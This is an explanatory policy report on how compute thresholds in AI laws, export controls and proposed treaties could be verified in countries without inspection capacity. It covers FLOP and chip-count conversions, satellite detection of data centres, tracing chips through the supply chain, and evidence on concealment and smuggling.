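# Verifying AI compute usage in countries without inspection capacity

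## What compute thresholds require and what some host states lack

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Several laws impose extra duties on a developer once the compute behind a model passes a fixed amount. Export rules restrict where the most powerful chips may go, and researchers have proposed treaties that would cap or register large training runs worldwide. Verifying compute means checking claims about it, such as how many chips a company has, where they are and how they were used last month. Part of that work has to be done on site, and the obvious candidate is the host state, the country where the chips operate, but some host states have nobody who could do it.

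### Compute, and why regulators chose it

Training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The computer runs examples through the model, measures how wrong the output is, and slightly adjusts billions of stored numbers, called weights, to improve the next output. Each addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, an explainer from the American think tank Third Way, compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is ten million billion billion operations over the whole of training.

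FLOP is a unit of quantity, like litres, while FLOP per second is a rate, like litres per minute. Specialists sometimes confuse the two. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and European rules by the Washington policy institute CSIS, defines FLOPs as operations per second, which would turn a limit on total work into a limit on speed. The difference matters to a verifier because a small group of chips running for a year can do the same work as a large group running for a month.

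Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so developers use specialised AI chips, most of them developed from the graphics processors in gaming computers. Operators mount the chips in servers, link thousands of them with fast networking so they work as one machine, and house them in data centres, large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. The company that trains the model often owns none of this equipment or the building. It may rent the chips from a cloud provider, which may lease the data centre space from a property firm, in a country where neither the provider nor the property firm has its head office.

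*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names three properties that make compute a better target for regulation than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Compute is detectable because large training runs need physical sites that draw a great deal of power, excludable because governments can withhold the chips, and quantifiable because operations can be counted and a law can specify a number. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, so a checking system would need the agreement of relatively few firms. But the Board also notes that a developer can avoid checks that depend on a chip's location or shipping record by renting capacity in another jurisdiction.

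Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado argues that the legal thresholds have no strong technical basis. Training grows more efficient, so the same compute buys more capability over time. Developers can also distil a large model, training a small one to imitate it with a fraction of the compute, and newer reasoning models use much of their compute after training, when answering questions. A verifier could therefore count every operation correctly and still pass a dangerous model. This is a serious objection to thresholds as policy, but a law that sets a threshold still needs someone able to check compliance.

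### Duties on developers

The EU's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold than any American law. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities," and therefore to pose systemic risk, unless its developer shows otherwise. Under *Article 52*, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition, or after it becomes clear that it will. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if nobody reported it.

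The developer supplies its own compute figure, which it can estimate from the hardware (which chips ran, and for how long) or from the model's design. The European Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its notice, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, lists requests for information, access to models, fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and withdrawal of a model from the market. A July 2026 regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, defines access to include source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission exercises all of these powers through the provider. If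 the servers are outside the Union, the host country's government has no part in the access procedure.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set two reporting thresholds. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and cloud providers had to report clusters that could exceed 10^20 operations per second and had networking above 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 figure remained in use. No model on the market had exceeded it when Biden's officials set it. Maldonado identifies Grok 3, in February 2025, as the first to do so, and cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

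California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adopted the figure and counts later fine-tuning towards it. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of certain risk assessments. New York then rewrote its act to track California's, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Illinois is the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). Of the three state laws, only California's is in force. The other dates in the table come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

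| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP in training | In force; Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations in training; clusters above 10^20 operations per second | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, fine-tuning included | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
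| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

More requirements may follow. In November 2026, Governor Newsom of California proposed mandatory third-party oversight and an emergency power to shut down AI systems, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*.

Few of these laws apply to data centre operators. CSIS notes that the California and New York acts cover only model developers, whereas an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would also have covered compute providers and auditors. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach that replaced it, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims about risk. Whether the law covers a developer depends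 on the amount of compute, and the state starts with the developer's own account of that amount.

Ansari finds the same dependence on self-reported compute figures in every regime compared, on both sides of the Atlantic. None had an independent technical means of confirming the figures, finding undisclosed runs, or noticing when a developer had split a run to stay under the threshold. Under the thresholds now in force, authorities can ask questions and impose fines, but they start from the developer's own figure.

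### Conditions on exported chips

American export controls apply to goods. In October 2022 and October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The controls also cover some of the machines that make such chips. The chip threshold is based on what a chip can do, so applying it doesn't require knowing how much compute any particular model used.

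The difficulty starts after the sale. Ansari points out that the controls assume someone can confirm who ends up using a chip and for what, and can notice diversion (the movement of chips through third countries away from their declared place or user). They also assume that someone can stop restricted parties from renting equivalent capacity remotely, which a US rule of November 2026 addresses. The controls do not provide any of these abilities.

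The legal duties here bind the exporter and the buyer, not the host state, but enforcing them depends heavily on the host state. A US official needs the Malaysian government's permission to enter a data centre in Malaysia, because American law gives no right of entry there. If a rack turns out to be empty, the official also needs Malaysian customs or police to find out where the chips went.

### Proposed treaty limits

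No international agreement in force appears to provide for verifying compute. In April 2026, Ansari described the proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. One would create an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Another, the "Global Compute Pause Button", would combine chip registries with hardware that stops working after a set number of operations.

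Treaties that set compute thresholds would give host states new duties. In one scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer notifies its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider confirms the notice before releasing the chips. If the notice goes to the host government, that government needs an office that can receive it and judge whether it is plausible.

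*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they tried seriously. One scheme it describes involves installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building another data centre that all parties have checked and trust. Both steps require a host government that can authorise the equipment and protect it afterwards.

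Political agreement may take longer than the engineering. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) note in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* that the first American plans for international control of nuclear material came in 1946, seven years before President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Negotiating the IAEA's statute took another three years, and it came into force a year after that.

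### Where the chips are

The United States hosts by far the most AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers and found about 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China. The New York Times, drawing on research at the University of Oxford, reported in June 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. These figures date from the first half of 2025, the dataset covers a minority of the world's AI supercomputers, and companies have built a great deal since. The figures are therefore better evidence of the general pattern, in which two countries host most AI compute and others host much smaller amounts, than of today's totals.

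Countries beyond the leading AI powers are becoming more ambitious. Bernabei and colleagues name France, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the states developing their own AI industries. A country with a single large site can have enough chips to train a model above the thresholds.

### Four missing capacities

"Without inspection capacity" sounds like a description of poor countries. It covers four separate gaps, and rich countries have some of them.

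A state may have no official register of which facilities hold AI chips, how many they hold and who operates them. An inspector then has nothing to compare a declaration with. Even the United States, the largest host, has this weakness. Reports on large clusters under Executive Order 14110 were the closest thing its government had to a general register of AI computing, and the reporting requirement ended when the order was revoked.

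A host state may have no staff who can tell an AI server from an ordinary one, read an operator's logs and judge whether the declared work fits the electricity bill. Even wealthy governments can be short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study in which the organisation Pour Demain judged the EU AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate for its future enforcement work, and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

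A state may also lack the legal power to enter premises. Britain has expert evaluators in its AI Security Institute, but Ansari notes that they have no statutory mandate and test models by agreement with developers. If a developer declined, their expertise would be of little use. In Kenya, a much poorer country with commercial data centres in Nairobi, the Data Protection Act of 2019 lets the Data Commissioner enter and search premises with a court warrant. But that power exists to protect personal data, and a court probably would not extend it to counting AI chips. Even if one did, the officers might not know what to look for.

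Last, a state may lack the authority to act on a finding by seizing chips, suspending an operator's licence or imposing a substantial fine. Malaysia, a middle-income country with a fast-growing data-centre industry, has part of the authority it would need. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export or transship high-performance AI chips of American origin, so its officials have legal grounds to stop a shipment without one. The requirement does not cover customers who use chips in Malaysia remotely from abroad.

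## Converting a threshold into chips, time and power

An inspector in a data centre can count chips, read a power meter and ask for logs. Comparing any of these with a threshold in FLOP takes a conversion:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

A chip's peak rate is the most operations it can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak that chips reach in practice. In large training runs, utilisation is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and a single failed part can stall the whole run.

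### Worked cases for the H100

The usual unit of comparison is the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Specialists express other hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same capacity. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Suppose it reaches 40% of that speed, though this figure will be wrong for many real runs. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 32,000 H100s running for 90 days, and reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 takes about 3,200.

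The number of chips determines roughly how much power a site needs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce treaty limits on AI, puts a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 10 megawatts (MW), or one kilowatt per chip, including the chip's share of the server.

| H100s | Power | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 290 days | 8 years |
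| 3,200 | 3.2 MW | 90 days | 2.5 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | 290 days |
| 32,000 | 32 MW | 9 days | 90 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | 29 days |

The last row has a peak rate of 10^20 operations per second. Executive Order 14110 required companies and individuals to report any cluster they possessed above that rate.

Using more chips shortens a run, but on a given type of chip the energy stays about the same. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million H100-hours, and so about 6.9 gigawatt-hours of electricity, whether the operator uses 1,000 chips or 10,000. An electricity bill can therefore rule out a large run if the verifier knows which chips are in the building. Otherwise the bill is weaker evidence, because newer chips do more arithmetic for the same energy.

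The accuracy of the result depends on the utilisation figure. At 60% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 21,000 chips, and at 30% it takes about 43,000. The European Commission's 30% margin of error would cover a developer that assumed 40% when the true figure was 50%, but it wouldn't cover a mistake about number format. Chips can process shorter, less precise numbers faster, and an H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The AI Act and California's SB 53 both count operations without adjusting for number length, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers lets the same chips reach a threshold in half the time.

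### Total processing performance

US export rules use a measure that adjusts for the length, in bits, of the numbers a chip works on. Total processing performance (TPP) is the chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by that length. If a chip supports several lengths, the highest result counts. For an H100 using 16-bit numbers, the result is about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the rate doubles and the length halves, so the result is the same.

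An older rule gives the same figure. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a 2025 quota of 790,000,000 TPP per country, which the law firm equates with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP per chip.

BIS has since rescinded most of that framework. Its current rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, uses a much smaller number. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Licence applicants must add up the TPP of every chip, according to the regulations as reproduced on the trade site CustomsMobile, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, which draw about 0.76 MW. At 40% utilisation, they would need about 380 days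 to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26.

Fewer chips are needed to reach a threshold if they are newer models. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), describes the H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory, and the two have the same processing performance. In a later analysis, IFP estimated that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, and that the lost B200 output would have 1.7 times the processing performance of the H200s. These figures imply that one B200 has the processing performance of about 2.3 H100s, or about 36,000 TPP. Counted in B200s, the American limit falls to about 335 chips, and a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 14,000 chips instead of 32,000. If a register lists the number of chips without their model names, estimates of computing power based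 on it could be wrong by more than a factor of two.

TPP can also overstate what a chip contributes to training. Nvidia's B300 runs three times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, according to IFP, so its 4-bit TPP is one and a half times its 8-bit TPP. The export rules use the higher figure. But IFP judged in December 2025 that most training probably did not use 4-bit arithmetic, though developers were exploring it. The export measure and the training thresholds can therefore rank the same two data centres differently.

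### Counting chips and accounting for hours

A cap on installed capacity is the easier kind to check. The inspector needs only the number of chips and their models, and the result holds until someone moves hardware. The American remote-access threshold is harder to check than it looks, because it applies to compute supplied to particular customers. If a whole site holds less than 12,000,000 TPP, the chip count is enough. At a larger site, the inspector also needs to know how much compute each customer rents.

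Verifying a cap on training requires evidence of what chips have done, because ten thousand H100s look the same whether they spent the year answering customers' questions or training one very large model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method they call compute accounting. The operator keeps a record of what its chips did. A verifier checks parts of the record, for instance by rerunning some of the declared work on trusted machines. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained to hide a prohibited run.

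The formula gives a sense of how complete such a record has to be. Ten thousand H100s supply 87.6 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs 6.9 million of them at 40% utilisation, so the operator has to account for more than 92% of the year. A careful verifier would ask for more. A cheat might run the chips more efficiently than 40%, and at full peak speed on 16-bit numbers the hidden run would need only 2.8 million chip-hours, which raises the share to about 97%. (A developer reporting its own compute uses the utilisation it measured. A verifier looking for hidden work has to use the highest utilisation that is physically plausible.)

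Counting chips is sometimes enough to verify a training cap too. Scher and Thiergart would start by excluding sites that are incapable of a large run. A thousand H100s running at their full 16-bit peak need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a yearly count would provide most of the verification needed for that threshold. Hosts without technical staff would benefit most, since counting chips takes much less expertise than reading logs. However, this works only if the site operates alone and the threshold stays the same.

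### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, because training is becoming more efficient, any threshold meant to cover dangerous capabilities must fall over time, which lets more actors breach it and makes enforcement more expensive. If the training requirement fell threefold a year, for example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^25 FLOP just over two years from now.

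McGuire reports in *China’s AI Chip Deficit* that the compute used for leading training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, if a threshold is set at the size of the largest run, the largest run will be ten times the threshold about 19 months later. Regulators can then raise the threshold to keep their workload manageable or lower it to keep up with the risk.

Developers can also divide a run among sites. During training, the chips must repeatedly combine their adjustments to the model, which is quick inside one building and slow between cities. Methods that exchange less data reduce this delay, and Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. Seven sites with 5,000 H100s each, drawing about 5 MW per site, would together reach 10^26 FLOP in about 83 days at 40% utilisation, or about 165 days if slow links halve utilisation.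 An inspector who visited only one site would correctly calculate that it needed about 19 months to reach the threshold alone. If the seven sites were in different countries, no host government would have records of the whole run.

Companies have commercial reasons to develop the same technique. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that such clusters are outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join sites across regions. The American remote-access rule accounts for this by adding together data centres networked to operate as a unified whole, so applying it means examining the connections as well as the chips.

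Compute spent after initial training is the hardest to count. In reinforcement learning, a common method at this stage, the model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts. This is inference, the same kind of work as answering a customer, so a log of chip activity may not clearly separate training from customer use. IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes inference as central to training and to improving models already in use.

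IFP's example also shows that TPP can understate a chip's capacity for inference. The H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits, has about a sixth of the H200's processing performance, but IFP found it 20% faster than the H100 at inference. Inference usually depends more on how quickly a chip reads its memory than on how quickly it calculates. Twelve million TPP could mean 760 H100s or roughly 4,500 H20s, and on IFP's figure the H20s would do about seven times as much inference. IFP published this comparison while arguing for a ban on H20 sales, but it is well established that inference relies on memory speed. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to cover inference and post-training as well as the first training run.

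### The thresholds in treaty proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four name a threshold. The four are the Global Compute Pause Button proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), and a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues (2025). The draft agreement aims to prevent the premature creation of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The third column of the table uses the H100 formula at 40% utilisation.

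| Proposal | Training ban above | H100s to reach it in 90 days | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on processing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Compute Pause Button | 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | None specified | None specified |
| Draft superintelligence agreement | 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring at 16 H100s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP per second, licence above 10^17 |
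| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP per second, licence above 10^18 |

The highest cap in these bans is about a thousand times the lowest, and the power needed to reach each cap in a given time differs by the same factor. A 90-day run at the highest cap needs about 320 MW, as much as a large power plant supplies. A 90-day run at the lowest cap needs about a third of a megawatt, far below the roughly 10 MW at which satellite images reliably reveal a data centre.

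Limits on processing rate can achieve much of what a training ban would, and an inspector can check them by counting chips. *A Narrow Path* would prohibit clusters faster than about 10,000 H100s. A cluster of that size would take about eight years to reach the proposal's own training limit of 10^27 FLOP, so a verifier who confirmed the chip count would have little need to reconstruct what the chips had done. The limit in *Keep the Future Human* is ten times looser, and a cluster at that limit could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days, so the verifier would need the logs as well.

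The draft superintelligence agreement makes the most allowance for erosion. It is the only one of the four with a numerical cap on post-training, set at 10^23 FLOP, whereas *A Narrow Path* would require a licence when a developer modifies a model in ways that increase its capabilities. The agreement's monitoring would start at 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary AI servers. At 40% utilisation, those chips could reach the post-training cap in about six months but would need five years to reach the training ban. Each small cluster would therefore pose a modest risk, but a host state would have to find and register equipment that many universities and small hosting firms could own.

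## Finding data centres where no registry exists

If a host state has no register of AI data centres, a verifier has to compile one. It can do much of this from abroad, because chip makers and their customers publish sales and spending figures, trading partners record shipments, and anyone can buy satellite images of a large site. Small sites are much harder to find, and some can still breach today's thresholds.

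Koopmanschap and Barten write that the verifier of a compute treaty has to prevent prohibited uses of monitored chips, get every new chip into a monitored facility, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as thresholds fall. Inspectors can monitor a chip as easily in a small cluster as in a large one, but a building that houses a small cluster looks more like an ordinary building, which leaves far more buildings to check. The eight treaty proposals they compared mostly address chips already under monitoring.

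### Tracing chips to their owners

One company or a handful of companies account for nearly all output at several stages of the AI chip supply chain. TSMC dominates the packaging step that joins processors to their memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI has estimated how much of the advanced wafer, packaging and memory output each leading chip designer used each quarter. An outsider can therefore roughly estimate world production without asking any host government.

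The next step is to divide that production among buyers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database, does this mainly from company statements and analysts' estimates. Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI splits that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. It then checks the result against each company's spending. Analysts put Meta's share at 11%, but that would have meant that Nvidia's part of Meta's budget shrank in 2025, during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.

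Koopmanschap and Barten report that this method traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to "other" owners. These figures appear to be H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, since Epoch AI describes 1 million H100-equivalents as about 5% of its total.

The "other" owners matter most to a verifier working in smaller host states. They include smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own hardware, national laboratories, and projects supported by governments outside the United States, which made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify most of these owners and leave roughly a million chips unexplained. That estimate is fragile. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract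 Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, an error of about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is as large as the unexplained remainder. An agency with the legal right to see Nvidia's invoices could produce much better estimates than researchers who work from earnings calls.

### Finding the buildings

Knowing who owns the chips does not tell a verifier where they are. Epoch AI's ownership data leaves out location, and American cloud companies often build abroad. Epoch AI keeps a separate directory of large sites. Its researchers start with news reports, satellite images and earlier work, then look for permits and company disclosures. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites in the directory house 15% of the 20.2 million chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news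 report or database, and that many sites under 100 MW could together hold a lot of compute. The warning concerned the United States, where local newspapers and public permits are plentiful, so coverage is probably worse in countries with fewer of either.

Satellites can find large sites because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and much of the equipment that removes it stands outdoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes other signs, including a very large hall with a flat, pale roof, rows of narrow backup generators along its walls, a substation, and clusters of cooling towers with wide circular fans. A building of the same size with only lorries around it is probably a warehouse. Images with a resolution of 50 centimetres are good enough, and commercial ones cost about $15 to several hundred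 dollars per square kilometre. Analysts who learn these patterns from American sites can still make mistakes elsewhere, because operators in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may put the substation indoors.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how much can be learned about a data centre without the host's help. Epoch AI followed the site, in Inner Mongolia, from land clearing in October 2023. It judged the first building to be running by June 2025 because the building was complete and some cooling-tower fans left coloured smears in the image, a sign that the blades were turning. For another building, in May 2026, it also noted cars parked out front. Working largely from the cooling equipment, it estimated that by August 2026 the site had 170 MW of computing equipment running, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

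A site's power can be estimated more reliably than its compute. Heim and Pilz argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number or type of chips inside, and the Federation's report accepts that the chips are not visible to cameras. To estimate Horinger's compute, Epoch AI had to assume which Huawei chips the site uses and rely on a report that about 76% of the area's racks were occupied. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Figures in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* work out at about 840 per megawatt for a Google site today and about 2,300 by 2028. A verifier who knew only a site's power could therefore be wrong about its compute by a factor of nearly five.

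### The smallest site a satellite can find

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They base this on cooling and electricity.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Electricity users that look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a small building | Other data centres, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
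| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary condensers beside a 12-metre container | Mid-size businesses, which number in the millions in the United States |

A 10 MW data centre can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where a cooling tower would stand out. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

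The evidence that satellites can find data centres above 10 MW but not smaller ones is thin. It comes from one open-source program, Joshua Clymer's Data Center Classifier (2025). In the available sample, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's true limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites it recognised, or how often it mistook other buildings for data centres. They acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

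The largest site the classifier missed, at 3.2 MW, could hold enough H100s to reach the EU's training threshold in about 90 days. If a developer split a run of 10^26 FLOP among seven 5 MW sites, each site would be in the untested range. Satellites are better suited to verifying the cluster limit of about 10,000 H100s in *A Narrow Path*.

The conversion from megawatts to chips is also imprecise. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, lists an H100 at 700 watts, so a 10 MW site may hold about 7,000 H100s instead of 10,000. But if the limit stays at 10 MW and newer chips reach the efficiency Epoch AI expects at Google's Omaha site in 2028, a site just under the limit could hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents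 and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 13 days.

### What local cooperation adds

Electricity records are the most obvious source that a verifier cannot get without help. AI data centres tend to draw a steady load day and night, while demand from most commercial buildings rises and falls. A utility could search its accounts for this pattern, but many other customers would match it, including other data centres and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. The search would give the verifier a shortlist to compare with satellite images, but it would miss a data centre that generates its own power off the grid. The records matter less for the largest sites, because their transmission lines are visible from space.

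Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from an angle, but the host state can close its airspace to them. Sensors that pick up vibration from pumps and fans have to be near the suspect building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but cannot be used to search a whole country.

Published permits are useful even when the host government does not help the verifier. At Horinger, a September 2026 local government notice that a building had passed its completion filing helped Epoch AI predict when the building would start running. Where officials do not publish such notices, the verifier has to ask for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, suggests also looking for data centres through the companies that sell them other specialised equipment. Many of those suppliers are likely to be in countries that cooperate.

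Employees can report a hidden site to a foreign agency without their government's permission, and Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective. But only the host state can protect an employee who stays in the country, and small sites have fewer employees who might come forward.

Customs officers can find chips in transit. The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport* reports that in June 2026, Malaysian officers inspecting the airport's free trade zone found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, which initial inquiries suggested were bound for another Asian country. A satellite could not have found these servers. The officers needed legal grounds and access to the cargo, but not the expertise to interpret training logs.

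### Deliberate hiding

Koopmanschap and Barten no longer trust the 10 MW figure if the operator is trying to hide. They think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. The largest hidden cluster could have roughly a million chips at most, because about that many have no identifiable owner.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible, but that large training runs there would be extremely hard because they need so much hands-on maintenance. The best chance to detect such a cluster would be during construction, because few companies make the pressure vessels, and cable-laying ships broadcast their positions. Technicians could reach the chips much more easily in a disused mine. An ordinary industrial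 building would be easier still to use, because the equipment would arrive in normal shipments and staff would come and go like any others. In a country with few building inspectors, a verifier should therefore worry more about industrial buildings than underwater sites.

### Following chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centres. Developers can link many small sites, so finding one large building may not reveal all their compute. Covert sites may also be very hard to find, while the supply chain that feeds them is narrow. In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, the verifier would record each chip when TSMC makes it, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm its installation in a monitored facility. The rules would bar transfers outside the system by default. If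 this worked perfectly, the verifier would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began.

That one search would be large, because the system would not cover chips that companies had already sold. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If growth continued at that pace and the verifier tracked every new chip, the older ones would make up about 38% of world capacity after one year and 15% after two. Their share would shrink, but their number would not fall until they wore out. If a host state already has a few thousand untracked H100s, tracking new chips would not show what those H100s are used for.

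The system would also miss chips from manufacturers outside it, mainly Huawei today. Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. It also estimates that smuggling ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028 would bring Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's. These small shares can still amount to many chips. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents, for example, run on Huawei chips. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers because it has found no evidence of significant sales abroad. If Huawei began exporting in quantity, a verifier who relied on Nvidia and its suppliers would not see the chips arrive.

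Resale is the hardest gap to close because a legitimate first buyer can sell chips on, leaving the verifier's record with the wrong owner and location. Remotely checking the location of known chips would help if the chips can report it. As compute thresholds fall, smaller thefts become worthwhile because a few stolen shipments could supply a prohibited run.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

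The best evidence on this leak comes from chip smuggling into China in breach of American export controls, which researchers have studied more closely than any other diversion of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's compute, enough to fill 66 sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each, the smallest size that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find.

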